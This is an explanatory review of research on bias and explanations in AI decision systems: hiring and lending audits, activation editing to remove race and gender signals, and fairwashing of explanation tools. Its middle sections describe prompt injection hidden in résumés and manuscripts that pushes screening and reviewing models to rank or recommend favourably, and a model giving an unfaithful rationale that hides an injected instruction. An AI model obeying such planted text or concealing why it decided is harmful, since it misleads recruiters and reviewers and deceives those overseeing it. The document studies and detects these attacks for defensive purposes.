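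These results don't show that an employer could choose which group benefits, because the bias always ran in the same direction. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found bias in the opposite direction in six small open-weight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Job postings that stressed competition and dominance lowered the models' scores for female candidates, and postings that stressed polish and cultural fit lowered them for non-White candidates. In the gender test, the job titles changed along with the wording, and the change in titles may account for some of the effect. The prompts also stated each candidate's race or gender outright, which real applications seldom do. Still, the two studies suggest that the direction of bias depends on the model and the text, and that auditors shouldn't look for bias against only one group.

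Newer models do better in plain tests. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of candidates for real job postings. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White-sounding names by 2.1 points. The later models either favoured Black-sounding names by at most 3 points or showed no clear gap. GPT-5.4-mini showed no clear gap for race or gender. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested four recent open-weight models with detailed job descriptions, which Karvonen and Marks had left out. Only one model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, showed significant differences between names associated with different ethnic groups and genders. In one case, it gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

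The problem may not have gone away. Gao and colleagues' prompts named the firm and the location but contained no culture text and no limit on interviews, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested had also looked fair until the researchers added such details. A detailed job description may make a model harder to sway, but Roy and colleagues also used different models, so their result can't show whether it does.

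Telling a model to be neutral does not reliably remove bias either. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Serena A. (2026) gave Japanese résumés to five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all five favoured women. Instructing the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference.

### Taking the names out

An employer could instead delete the names before the model reads the résumés. To test this, Karvonen and Marks anonymised the résumés and added one line saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. The researchers matched the colleges roughly on region and academic standing.

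With Meta's text in the prompt, all four open-weight models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. The average gap was between 2 and 3 points for two models and almost 8 points for Mistral and Gemma-3 12B. Colleges also differ in prestige and academic focus, so the models could have been responding to those instead of race. The main evidence that they were responding to race is that the internal remedy, an edit the researchers had built from names in a different set of texts, also removed most of the college gap.

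Colleges are only one such clue. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 4,000 variants of 100 anonymised résumés for Singapore. A model could infer ethnicity just from the languages a candidate listed, and hobbies and activities helped it infer gender. An employer can't remove all these clues without losing information it has good reason to ask for. Tan and colleagues also report that asking the model for an explanation may increase the bias.

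### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks propose a remedy that changes how the model represents the résumé but leaves the résumé itself unchanged. At each layer, or stage of processing, a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where many concepts correspond roughly to a direction. The method, affine concept editing, finds the directions for race and gender and moves every point to a neutral position along them.

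The first step is to run the model on two sets of texts that differ in the attribute, such as texts about people with typically White and typically Black names. The researchers used short artificial scenarios about hiring, credit and similar decisions, and no résumés. At each layer they average the activations $\mathbf{h}(x)$ over each set:

$$\mathbf{r}_{+} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_{+}}[\mathbf{h}(x)], \qquad \mathbf{r}_{-} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_{-}}[\mathbf{h}(x)]$$

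The difference between the two averages points from one group towards the other. Some dimensions vary widely for reasons unrelated to race and would dominate this difference, so the second step divides each dimension by its standard deviation $\boldsymbol{\sigma}$. This is the "whitening" of the direction, a statistical term that has nothing to do with race. The result is then scaled to length 1:

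$$\tilde{\mathbf{d}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}_{+} - \mathbf{r}_{-}}{\boldsymbol{\sigma} + \epsilon}, \qquad \mathbf{u} = \frac{\tilde{\mathbf{d}}}{\lVert \tilde{\mathbf{d}} \rVert}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The third step finds the neutral point, halfway between the positions of the two groups along $\mathbf{u}$:

$$b = \tfrac{1}{2}\left( \langle \mathbf{r}_{+}, \mathbf{u} \rangle + \langle \mathbf{r}_{-}, \mathbf{u} \rangle \right)$$

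The angle brackets measure how far a point lies along the direction. The last step happens while the model is reading a real application. At every layer and every token, the software takes the current activations $\mathbf{v}$ and shifts them to the neutral point for both attributes:

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race, gender}\}} \left( \langle \mathbf{v}, \mathbf{u}_d \rangle - b_d \right) \mathbf{u}_d$$

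Suppose the White average lies at 6 along the race direction and the Black average at 2. The neutral point is their midpoint, 4. An application at 5.5 moves down by 1.5 and one at 2.5 moves up by 1.5, so both end at 4, and everything perpendicular to that direction stays the same. If the race and gender directions aren't exactly perpendicular, correcting one slightly disturbs the other. When the researchers tried the simpler edit of setting the position to zero on the Gemma-3 models, the models could no longer give valid answers.

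The table shows the race gap in interview rates, averaged over the four instructions. Positive numbers mean a higher interview rate for Black candidates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a set of exam questions that measures general ability.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's text | With Meta's text and the edit | Change in MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
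| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias was typically under 1 per cent and always below 2.5 per cent across all conditions. These figures are averages over the four instructions, but an employer would use only one. The largest single gap left after the edit was 5.4 points, between men and women for Gemma-3 12B.

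The edit can also change how strict a model is. In the Meta condition, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5 to 67 per cent. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of the bias, but that can't account for this one, because acceptance rose even for Black candidates, the group the model had favoured. The model accepted 59 per cent of them before the edit and 67 per cent of both groups afterwards. An employer with a fixed number of interviews would have to recalibrate.

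The main practical limit is access to the model. An employer can edit an open-weight model that it runs itself, but one that rents a commercial model depends on the provider to make the edit. Outside auditors with black-box access can't see whether the edit is switched on, so they still have to test the model's decisions. The method also needs examples labelled with the attribute, so it does nothing about an influence nobody has thought of.

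### Fair decisions with a hidden difference

If models hold a usable representation of race, a model that passes an outcome audit may still be able to discriminate. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for such a case in mortgage lending. They gave Gemma-3 12B 1,500 pairs of applications, identical except that one had a typically Black name and the other a typically White name. The model approved 27.13 per cent of the applications with Black names and 27.27 per cent of those with White names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, and the split between them was consistent with chance, with 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name.

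Inside the model, however, the two versions moved apart. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the activations for the White name from those for the Black name at each layer $l$ and averaged over the $N$ pairs:

$$\mu^{l} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \left( h^{l}_{i,B} - h^{l}_{i,W} \right)$$

The length of this average difference grew from nearly 0 at the first layer to about 1,200 at the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 at the last. To test whether the difference could affect decisions, the researchers added a multiple $\alpha$ of it to the activations of individual applications, replacing $h^{l}$ with $h^{l} + \alpha\mu^{l}$. They pushed 32 approved applications with White names towards the Black average. In the middle layers, the strongest push turned almost all the approvals into refusals. In the late layers it did very little, although the difference was largest there. When they added the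 late-layer difference in a middle layer, every decision flipped.

The researchers conclude that the model keeps information about race and learns to disregard it in the later layers. But the pushes were very large, at 10 to 40 times the average difference between the groups, and the undisturbed model made fair decisions. The late-layer difference is also much longer than the middle-layer one, so the same multiple of it is a stronger push. As a control, they repeated the test with differences between names of the same race, which were smaller and flipped far fewer decisions.

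The effect also ran in only one direction, as pushing refused applications either way hardly ever produced an approval. In Llama-3.1-8B the pushes mostly made the output incoherent. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were instead the easier ones to flip. An auditor therefore can't assume that a hidden difference harms the same group in every model. Gemma-3 12B itself favoured Black candidates by 10 points in the hiring test with Meta's text, but in the mortgage test, pushing applications towards the Black average led to refusals.

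A search by another language model also found prompts that produced a gap in approvals without telling the mortgage model to discriminate. An auditor who finds no gap with one prompt therefore has only weak evidence about what the model will do with another. Auditors can't yet easily examine the model's internals instead. Tripathy and Buckmann tried sparse autoencoders, a tool that splits activations into features that people can often interpret, and found no feature that corresponded to race.

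### More thinking, more flips

The three reasoning models that Pan and colleagues tested flipped their decisions more often with thinking on. The researchers also traced what happened to each counterfactual pair. The 41,404 pairs across all nine combinations of model and task divided as follows.

| | Same decision with thinking | Different decisions with thinking |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision without thinking** | 37,208 | 3,508 |
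| **Different decisions without thinking** | 620 | 68 |

Thinking resolved 620 of the 688 flips that existed without it, or 90 per cent. But it also created 3,508 new ones, by splitting 8.6 per cent of the more than 40,000 pairs that had agreed. Pan and colleagues accept that thinking created more flips than it resolved largely because so many more pairs had agreed to begin with. However, the new flips were not close calls, since the average difference in the probability of a yes in those pairs rose from 0.02 to 0.84.

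Group averages barely moved because the new flips ran in both directions. In 1,638 of them the yes went to the man or the White person, and in 1,870 to the woman or the non-White person. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the numbers of new flips in each direction and $N$ is the number of pairs, the new flips change the difference between the groups' rates by

$$\frac{c_1 - c_2}{N} = \frac{1638 - 1870}{41404} \approx -0.0056$$

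or about half a percentage point. This total mixes three tasks in which a yes means different things, so single tasks give a clearer picture. When the task was to predict reoffending, thinking created 344 flips in Qwen3-32B and 351 in QwQ-32B, out of 5,000 pairs each. Qwen3's divided 170 to 174, and its group gap stayed at 1 point or less. In QwQ, 269 of the flips predicted reoffending only for the non-White version and 82 only for the White one, and the group gap rose from 0.3 to 3.7 points. An auditor who compared group rates would notice the problem in QwQ and miss almost as many flips in Qwen3.

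The flips in Qwen3 may not reflect racial bias. The models ran without random sampling, so the same text always produced the same answer, but changing one word near the start can change the rest of a long chain of thought. Swapping a word unrelated to race or sex would show how many flips come from this instability alone. The cause may matter little to the person who gets the worse answer, but it affects the remedy, because editing the race direction can't fix a model's sensitivity to any change of wording.

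## Hidden text in job applications and research papers

A job applicant can't edit the employer's prompt but can put text in a résumé that software extracts and a human reader doesn't see. Some researchers have hidden text in their papers in the same way to influence reviews. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone places text in a document so that a model reading it acts in that person's favour.

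### What applicants hide

In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ. Their detector flagged 2,030 of them, about 1 per cent. Most of the hidden text consisted of skills, work experience or requirements copied from the job advertisement, rather than instructions to the model. Such content made up 90.5 per cent of cases in résumés from a product that matches applicants to jobs, and 95.7 per cent in résumés from employers' applicant-tracking systems.

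Among the tracking-system résumés, which go back to 2019, between 0.6 and 0.8 per cent had hidden text in each half-year until the end of 2023. The share jumped to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent in the second half of 2025. In the matching product, the share fell from around 1.5 per cent in mid-2024 to about 1 per cent in late 2025, but the estimated number of résumés with hidden text still grew because more people applied. The paper's abstract describes a noticeable increase over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 but not 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and that fear of detection caused the fall, but they could not test either idea.

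The early cases also show that before language models screened applications, applicants were already hiding keywords from recruiters to get past software that searched for those words.

### Repeating, omitting or disclosing

Suppose a hidden line in a job application lists a security certificate that the applicant doesn't hold. The model recommends an interview and cites the certificate. A counterfactual pair confirms that the certificate changed the decision. The rationale is therefore faithful, but it misleads the recruiter because the application contains a false claim. The recruiter could catch this by looking for the certificate on the printed page.

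Suppose the hidden line tells the model to recommend the applicant, and the model does so, citing the twelve years of experience listed on the résumé. This rationale is unfaithful, but comparing it with the résumé would not reveal this. The model could also tell the recruiter that the file contains text addressed to an AI system.

Most of the hidden text that Zhang and colleagues found was planted content. Even a perfectly faithful model would not solve this most common form of the problem, because it would accurately report that it had relied on a false or invisible qualification. Their data contained no rationales or hiring decisions, so they could not tell how often this happens. In Linzmayer and Elhadad's medical test, GPT-5.4's visible answers left out a bare assertion more often than a made-up finding, which suggests that planted facts may appear in rationales more often than planted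 instructions.

### Comparing the page with the extracted text

A hidden list of skills reads like a visible one, so detectors that analyze only the wording tend to miss it. Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which had confirmed hidden text. Two detectors found 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87, but it flagged so many ordinary résumés that fewer than 1% of its flags were correct.

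The researchers therefore built two detectors that look for text a person can't see. The Hybrid Cascade Detector measures the size of each piece of text, its contrast with the background and how much ink it leaves on the rendered page. It sends anything nearly invisible to a language model, which classifies it as attempted manipulation or something harmless, such as a fragment of a watermark. The Visual Discrepancy Analyzer turns the pages into images and extracts the text separately. A vision-language model then looks for extracted words that don't appear in the images.

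Both detectors processed 62,029 résumés, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

| | Résumés | Checked by hand | Confirmed manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged by both** | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| **Flagged by the cascade only** | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| **Flagged by the visual analyser only** | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| **Flagged by neither** | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

Precision is the share of flagged résumés that really contain a manipulation. Scaling the hand-checked samples up to the full groups gives

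$$\text{cascade: } \frac{517 + 0.60 \times 276}{517 + 276} \approx 86.1\%, \qquad \text{visual analyser: } \frac{517 + 41}{517 + 85} \approx 92.7\%$$

The visual analyser was more precise, but it took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé, and it sometimes timed out on long ones. The cascade took 1.35 seconds and cost about a hundredth of a cent, so the researchers used it for the full count.

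They describe the resulting 1 per cent as a conservative lower bound, but the table doesn't quite support that. In this sample the cascade raised about 110 false alarms and missed 41 known cases, so its count could be slightly too high. It could also be far too low. A check of 100 unflagged résumés found no hidden text, but up to about 3 per cent of all unflagged résumés could still contain it, which would be more cases than the detectors found.

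*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) applies the same comparison to hidden instructions. The tool first searches a document for phrases typical of instructions to a model. It then renders that part of the page as an image, runs text recognition on it, and reports any words that are in the file but not in the image. On 3,257 papers accepted by ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, it raised three flags, all false (a rate of 0.092 per cent). It also found the hidden text in all 113 real documents known to contain some. Murray had collected most of those documents by searching the web for familiar phrases, so the tool may do worse on unusual wording. It would probably miss a hidden list of skills, because it checks visibility only where the text looks like an instruction.

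### When self-promotion raises a ranking

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested whether such text improves a candidate's ranking. They gave two models ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job and asked for a ranking. One résumé contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications but either praised the candidate or instructed the model to put the candidate first. In some pools all ten candidates had five years of experience, and in others half had ten years. The table shows how many places the résumé with the extra sentence rose on average.

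| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Praise, equal candidates | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Instruction, equal candidates | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Praise, more experienced candidate | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Instruction, more experienced candidate | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Praise, less experienced candidate | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction, less experienced candidate | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Praise alone hardly changed GPT-4o-mini's rankings, but it strongly affected DeepSeek's when the candidates were otherwise equal, much as cues of style and labelling affect model judges. The largest effect, a gain of 6.5 places, is the most worrying for an employer. If DeepSeek normally put the five less experienced candidates last, their average place would be eighth, and a gain of that size would move one of them to the top or close to it.

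The advantage shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and was close to zero once about 80 per cent had done so. Much of this is arithmetic. Suppose $k$ of $N$ equal candidates add the sentence and the model puts all of them at the top. Their average gain is

$$\frac{N+1}{2} - \frac{k+1}{2} = \frac{N-k}{2}$$

In a ranking of ten candidates, hidden text can raise the résumés that contain it by an average of at most 4.5 places when one candidate uses it, 1 place when eight do, and none when everyone does. DeepSeek's 4.2 places for a single résumé was near the maximum. The model can be just as easy to sway when eight candidates use hidden text. If it ranked all eight above the other two, those two would each lose four places on average. Baxi and colleagues did not measure those losses. The limit applies only to rankings, since a model that scores each file separately could raise everyone's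 score.

Real applicants mostly hide factual claims in their applications. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, where models rated candidates as no match, a potential match or a strong match for a job. For Llama 3.1 8B, invented work experience improved the rating in 27 per cent of cases, a direct instruction in 18 per cent and hidden keywords in 9 per cent. The order was the same for two other small models. Lists of skills, the most common type in Zhang and colleagues' data, may therefore be a poor way to influence a language model, though they could still get past a keyword filter. Reasoning seemed to help models resist hidden text. All types of hidden text together succeeded about 95 per cent of the time against GPT-5 Mini with minimal reasoning, and between 17 and 26 per cent of the time with high reasoning, depending on where the text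 was.

### Hidden requests to reviewers

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers were hiding requests for favourable reviews in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2026) found 18 such papers on the preprint server arXiv. Ten asked for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, and two asked for both. The other three dictated an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to list. A model that followed the outline would give reasons largely chosen by the paper's author. Eighteen is a minimum, because authors could have removed the text before making a paper public.

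One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a trap doesn't need to favour the author. Murray found a more convincing trap in one preprint, an instruction for the model to include a marker phrase and otherwise leave the review unchanged.

The first tests suggested that the requests might not work. Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, added such a request to two rejected papers and had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The average rating went from 8.3 to 8.7 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and the reviews still listed weaknesses. But GPT-4o rated both papers so highly without the request that the ratings had little room to rise. Lin saw no effect in a small test where the reviewer had explicitly asked for criticism.

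Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, avoided this problem by also testing hostile requests, using 1,000 conference submissions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave accepting scores to 94 per cent of papers with no request, 100 per cent with a favourable one and 0 per cent with a hostile one. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 54, 100 and 0 per cent. The ratings from three open models barely changed, but more than half of them were not valid values on the scale, so these models may have been poor at following any instruction. Keuper placed the request directly before the paper's text in the prompt. In a separate check, software that read the page as an image did not pick up hidden text, so whether a request reaches the model depends on how the reviewer's tool reads the file.

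Hidden requests seemed to have much less effect on GPT-5-mini in two other experiments. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a general request raised the model's average rating on 1,441 papers only from 6.86 to 7.21. More specific requests had a larger effect. The model gave 30 per cent of papers a perfect 10, a score it had otherwise never given, and a request to list a single weakness also worked 30 per cent of the time. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked at papers that a model had first scored below 8. A hidden request raised GPT-5-mini's score for 10 to 20 per cent of them, depending on the conference. Across all three conferences, the figure was 76 per cent for Gemini-3-Flash and 9.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. These experiments worded the request differently and gave the reviewer different instructions, so a single success rate for hidden prompts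 would mean little.

### The unread rationales

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* came closest to examining whether the reviews revealed the hidden request. It sorted the listed strengths and weaknesses into topics and compared their distribution with and without the general request. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 0.0003 for strengths and 0.0010 for weaknesses, compared with 0.031 and 0.043 between human and model reviews. The ratings had risen, but the reasons covered topics in almost the same proportions, so a reader would have had little to notice. However, sorting by topic ignores how severe a criticism is, and the totals would not show whether a few reviews mentioned the request.

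Keuper measured how similar the arguments were to those of human reviewers and found some change. Li and colleagues counted negative expressions and found fewer of them in 39 per cent of Claude Haiku 4.5's reviews of low-scored papers. They interpret this as softer criticism, but the count would also fall in many reviews by chance, and the figure needs to be compared with the share of reviews in which the count rose. Baxi and colleagues asked for a two- or three-sentence justification for every candidate and stored the full outputs, but analysed only the ranks. Mu and colleagues analysed the match labels.

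None of these studies reports how often a rationale repeated planted facts, omitted a planted instruction or disclosed it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public contest in which one scoring criterion was whether an agent's response showed awareness of the planted instruction. Mu and colleagues also trained models to point out instructions that didn't belong in a document. This cut the success of hidden text by 15.4 percentage points but raised false rejections by 10.4 points. A planted list of skills, however, contains no instruction for the model to point out.

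An auditor could measure all three outcomes by running each file twice, once with all the text the software extracts and once with only the text visible on the page. If the hidden text changes the decision more often than rerunning an unchanged file does, the auditor would search the rationales for the planted fact or a mention of the instruction. For the résumé rankings, the auditor could start with the justifications that Baxi and colleagues stored.

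## Explanation tools for statistical models and the legal duty to explain

Before language models could write rationales, lenders and courts used statistical models that took facts about a person, such as age, income and years in a job, and returned a decision or a risk score without reasons. Researchers built tools to explain these outputs, and others soon found that a company could use the explanations to make an unfair model look fair. The same concern now applies to language models' rationales, and it matters legally because European and American law requires companies to explain many of these decisions.

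### Three kinds of explanation

A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate tool that runs after the decision. LIME, from 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and records the model's answer for each. It then fits a weighted sum of the applicant's features to those answers, counting close copies more than distant ones. The weights form the explanation, which might include a large negative weight on debt. SHAP, from 2017, also gives each feature a weight, but divides the result among the features by a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of a joint effort.

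A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. In an example from Bordt and colleagues, an applicant who was refused a loan would have received it if their income had been 10,000 euros higher. The tool searches for any change that would alter the decision, and the company decides which one to pass on. This differs from a counterfactual pair, in which the auditor chooses the factor to change.

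A company can also explain the whole model at once with a surrogate, a simple model (such as a short list of rules) that imitates the real one.

### A fair imitation of an unfair model

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, used surrogates to show how a company could deceive an auditor. They defined fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. In their scenario, a group of people complains about a model, and the company responds with a surrogate that makes nearly the same decisions but treats men and women, or Black and White people, more equally. Two numbers describe how well this works. Unfairness is the departure from demographic parity, the gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions. Fidelity is the share of people on whom the surrogate $e$ and the real model $b$ agree:

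$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mathbb{1}[e(x) = b(x)]$$

The researchers trained one model on 1994 US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and another on the records of offenders in Florida to predict who would reoffend within two years. For each model, they then searched for rule lists at most half as unfair as the model and kept the one with the highest fidelity.

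| | Unfairness of the model | Unfairness of the rule list | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Income, by sex** | 0.13 | 0.058 | 0.908 |
| **Reoffending, by race** | 0.17 | 0.080 | 0.748 |

The income result is more worrying, because people would question a rule list whose predictions differed from the model's for a quarter of offenders. A separate auditing tool ranked sex as the second most important feature in the income model but the least important in its rule list.

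High fidelity gives little protection because a gap between groups can depend on a small number of decisions. Suppose a surrogate differs from the model only for members of one group, who make up a share $p$ of the population. It can then narrow the gap by $\delta$ while disagreeing with the model about a fraction $p\delta$ of all people. If women are a third of the population, narrowing the gap from 0.13 to 0.058 takes different answers for only

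$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times (0.13 - 0.058) = 0.024$$

or 2.4 per cent of people. The actual rule list disagreed with the model about 9 per cent of them, probably because a few rules can't reproduce a complex model even when their author is honest.

A single complainant is even easier to satisfy, because the surrogate has to match only one decision. Aïvodji and colleagues examined 2,634 women who had an unfavourable prediction and for whom the model showed a gap of more than 0.05 among the people most similar to them. For each woman, they found a rule list that agreed with the model's decision and had no gap among those similar people.

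Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, repeated the test with four kinds of model and four measures of unfairness, and added data on customers of a Portuguese bank and Taiwanese credit-card holders. In every combination, they found a simple logistic regression surrogate with less than half the model's unfairness. The surrogates' fidelity stayed above 92 per cent for income, 96 per cent for the bank, 81 per cent for reoffending and 90 per cent for credit-card default. The credit-card result matters least because those models' own gaps were only 0.01 to 0.04.

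The 2021 study also tested two ways an auditor might catch a fairwashed surrogate. The first was to try it on people it wasn't made for, but it usually matched the model about as well on them and looked about as fair. The second was to wait for the company to update its model and see whether the surrogate still matched. In one test on the income data, a surrogate that matched a neural network 95 per cent of the time also matched three other kinds of model 93 to 95 per cent of the time. Honest surrogates had only slightly higher fidelity than fairwashed ones, so an auditor can't tell them apart by fidelity alone.

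However, an auditor who can measure fidelity already has the model's decisions. If the auditor also knows each person's group, they can calculate the gap of 0.13 directly, without the surrogate. Fairwashing works on people who see only the explanation or check only its accuracy.

LIME and SHAP do not reliably reveal discrimination, because a company can build a discriminatory model for which both tools rank harmless features as the most important.

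### Explanations between opponents

Bordt and colleagues argue that better tools won't solve the problem. They start with a bank and a refused applicant, whose opposed interests give the bank a reason to prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) lists further motives, including avoiding blame, deterring unwanted applicants and raising profits.

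These interests aren't always opposed. A lender loses money by refusing good borrowers and may benefit from telling applicants what to improve. Bordt and colleagues accept that a long relationship gives the provider a reason to be truthful, although a refused applicant may have only one exchange with the lender. The incentive is less direct with language models, because the company doesn't write the rationale and can only choose the model and prompt that produce it.

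Bordt and colleagues also argue that the company has many explanations to choose from. On a standard German credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person. Fixing the explanation method doesn't remove this choice, because the company also picks the model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. SHAP's explanations also looked much the same for a breast-cancer model with 96 per cent accuracy and for one trained on random labels.

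Goethals and colleagues applied several counterfactual methods to one refused loan application from an Australian dataset. According to one method, having a bank account would have been enough for approval. According to another, having more investments would have been enough. A third changed all fourteen features, including the applicant's sex.

SHAP adds a further choice, because it compares the applicant with a reference population. In a constructed example, a lender approves everyone in group A but approves members of group B only if they have a high income. Half the population belongs to each group, and half of each group has a high income. The lender refuses a member of B with a low income. Let $v(S)$ be the average approval rate when the features in $S$ take her values and the others take the values of people in the reference population. With two features, $i$ and $j$, the SHAP weight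 of $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(i) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(i,j) - v(j)\right]$$

| | Compared with everyone | Compared with group B only |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither feature fixed** | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| **Her income fixed** | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| **Her group fixed** | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| **Both fixed** | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| **Weight of income** | −0.375 | −0.50 |
| **Weight of group** | −0.375 | 0.00 |

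Both calculations are correct. When she is compared with everyone, her group counts as much against her as her income does, but when she is compared only with other members of B, her group doesn't count at all. A comparison within one group can never reveal discrimination against that group, so an auditor who receives SHAP weights needs to know the reference population.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complex model generally has no single true reason for a decision. That holds for the weights an explanation assigns to features, but less so for counterfactual explanations, since many of them can be true at once. When a company misleads with counterfactuals, it does so by choosing which true ones to give. Some questions also have only one answer. For instance, the lender would have approved the refused applicant in the example if she had belonged to group A, whichever reference population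 SHAP uses.

The problem of choice is worse for language models. Two people can apply the same version of LIME to the same model and compare the results, but no fixed procedure defines a rationale, and another run may produce different reasons for the same decision. Rationales do have one advantage over LIME and SHAP, which run after the decision and can't affect it. A chain of thought can affect the decision, as Zaman and Srivastava's mediation tests showed.

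Bordt and colleagues consider two situations in which an examiner might try to test the company's explanations. In the first, she can only query the model and the explanation tool. She can check that the explanations are consistent with the decisions, but she could use the same access to test the decisions directly for discrimination. In the second, she also has the source code and the training data. She can then confirm that the company ran the tool properly, but not that its explanation is correct, because there is no standard for a correct explanation. In both situations, they advise her to ignore the explanations and run her own tests.

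This goes a little too far. An examiner can test 20 columns of data one by one, but a loan application written in prose has no columns to go through. If a rationale mentions a broker's flattering remark, she has something specific to test. She also has more reason to believe that rationale than a reassuring one, because the company would rather not have disclosed it. Bordt and colleagues wrote about tabular data and didn't consider this use, but their main advice still applies, since she would have to test the decisions herself to confirm that the remark affected them.

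### Useful explanations and detectable lies

Explanations remain useful when both sides want the same thing. Bordt and colleagues give the examples of developers looking for faults in their own model and doctors working with the makers of a diagnostic system. Having many explanations helps in these settings, because each can reveal something different. Goethals and colleagues note that a loan applicant can also benefit if the bank provides several explanations. The applicant could then choose the easiest route to approval, and the bank would have less opportunity to hide an awkward explanation.

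Auditors can also detect some manipulated explanations. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested a measure called AXE. It rests on the idea that the features an explanation calls important should predict the model's decisions. If an explanation names income, AXE finds the real people whose incomes are closest to the applicant's and checks whether most of them received the same decision from the model. Over $\nu$ people, the score is

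$$\text{AXE} = \frac{1}{\nu} \sum_{i=1}^{\nu} \mathbb{1}\left[\, \text{majority decision among the nearest neighbours of } x_i = m(x_i) \,\right]$$

where $m(x_i)$ is the model's decision on person $i$ and the neighbours are nearest on the $n$ features that this person's explanation ranks highest. AXE uses only real records and the model's decisions on them, so it doesn't depend on how the model treats artificial ones.

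Rawal and colleagues built models that based their decisions on race or sex but misled LIME or SHAP, using one dataset on lending and two on crime. For each model, they scored an explanation that named the protected feature and others that named a decoy. In all 10 tests, the measure AXE gave the correct explanation the highest score, between 0.955 and 1, while the decoy explanations scored between 0.68 and 0.77. They also tested two older measures, which alter some of a person's features and record how much the model's output changes. One failed to rank the correct explanation above the decoys in 3 of the 10 tests, and the other failed in 7.

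The models in the test cases used only the protected feature, so comparing approval rates between the groups would have exposed them. Real discrimination is usually mixed with legitimate factors, which makes it harder to detect. AXE also measures prediction rather than cause. If a lender relies on postcodes and most people in some postcodes belong to one ethnic group, ethnicity could score well even though the model never uses it. The auditor also needs data on the protected feature and has to think of including it among the candidate explanations. AXE is more useful for rejecting a company's false explanation than for establishing the true one.

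### What records can't show and tests can

Popoola and Sheppard claim a more fundamental limit. They call explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant feature receive the same explanations, on the whole, whatever their group:

$$P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\, A = a) = P(E \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x,\, A = b)$$

Here $E$ is the explanation and $X_{\text{rel}}$ denotes the relevant features. They argue that nobody can establish this from observational data (records of decisions as they happened) without causal assumptions. Each record shows a person in only one group, so it can't show what explanation the same person would have received in the other. An auditor therefore needs counterfactual versions of people, matches with similar people from the other group, or a causal model of how the data arose.

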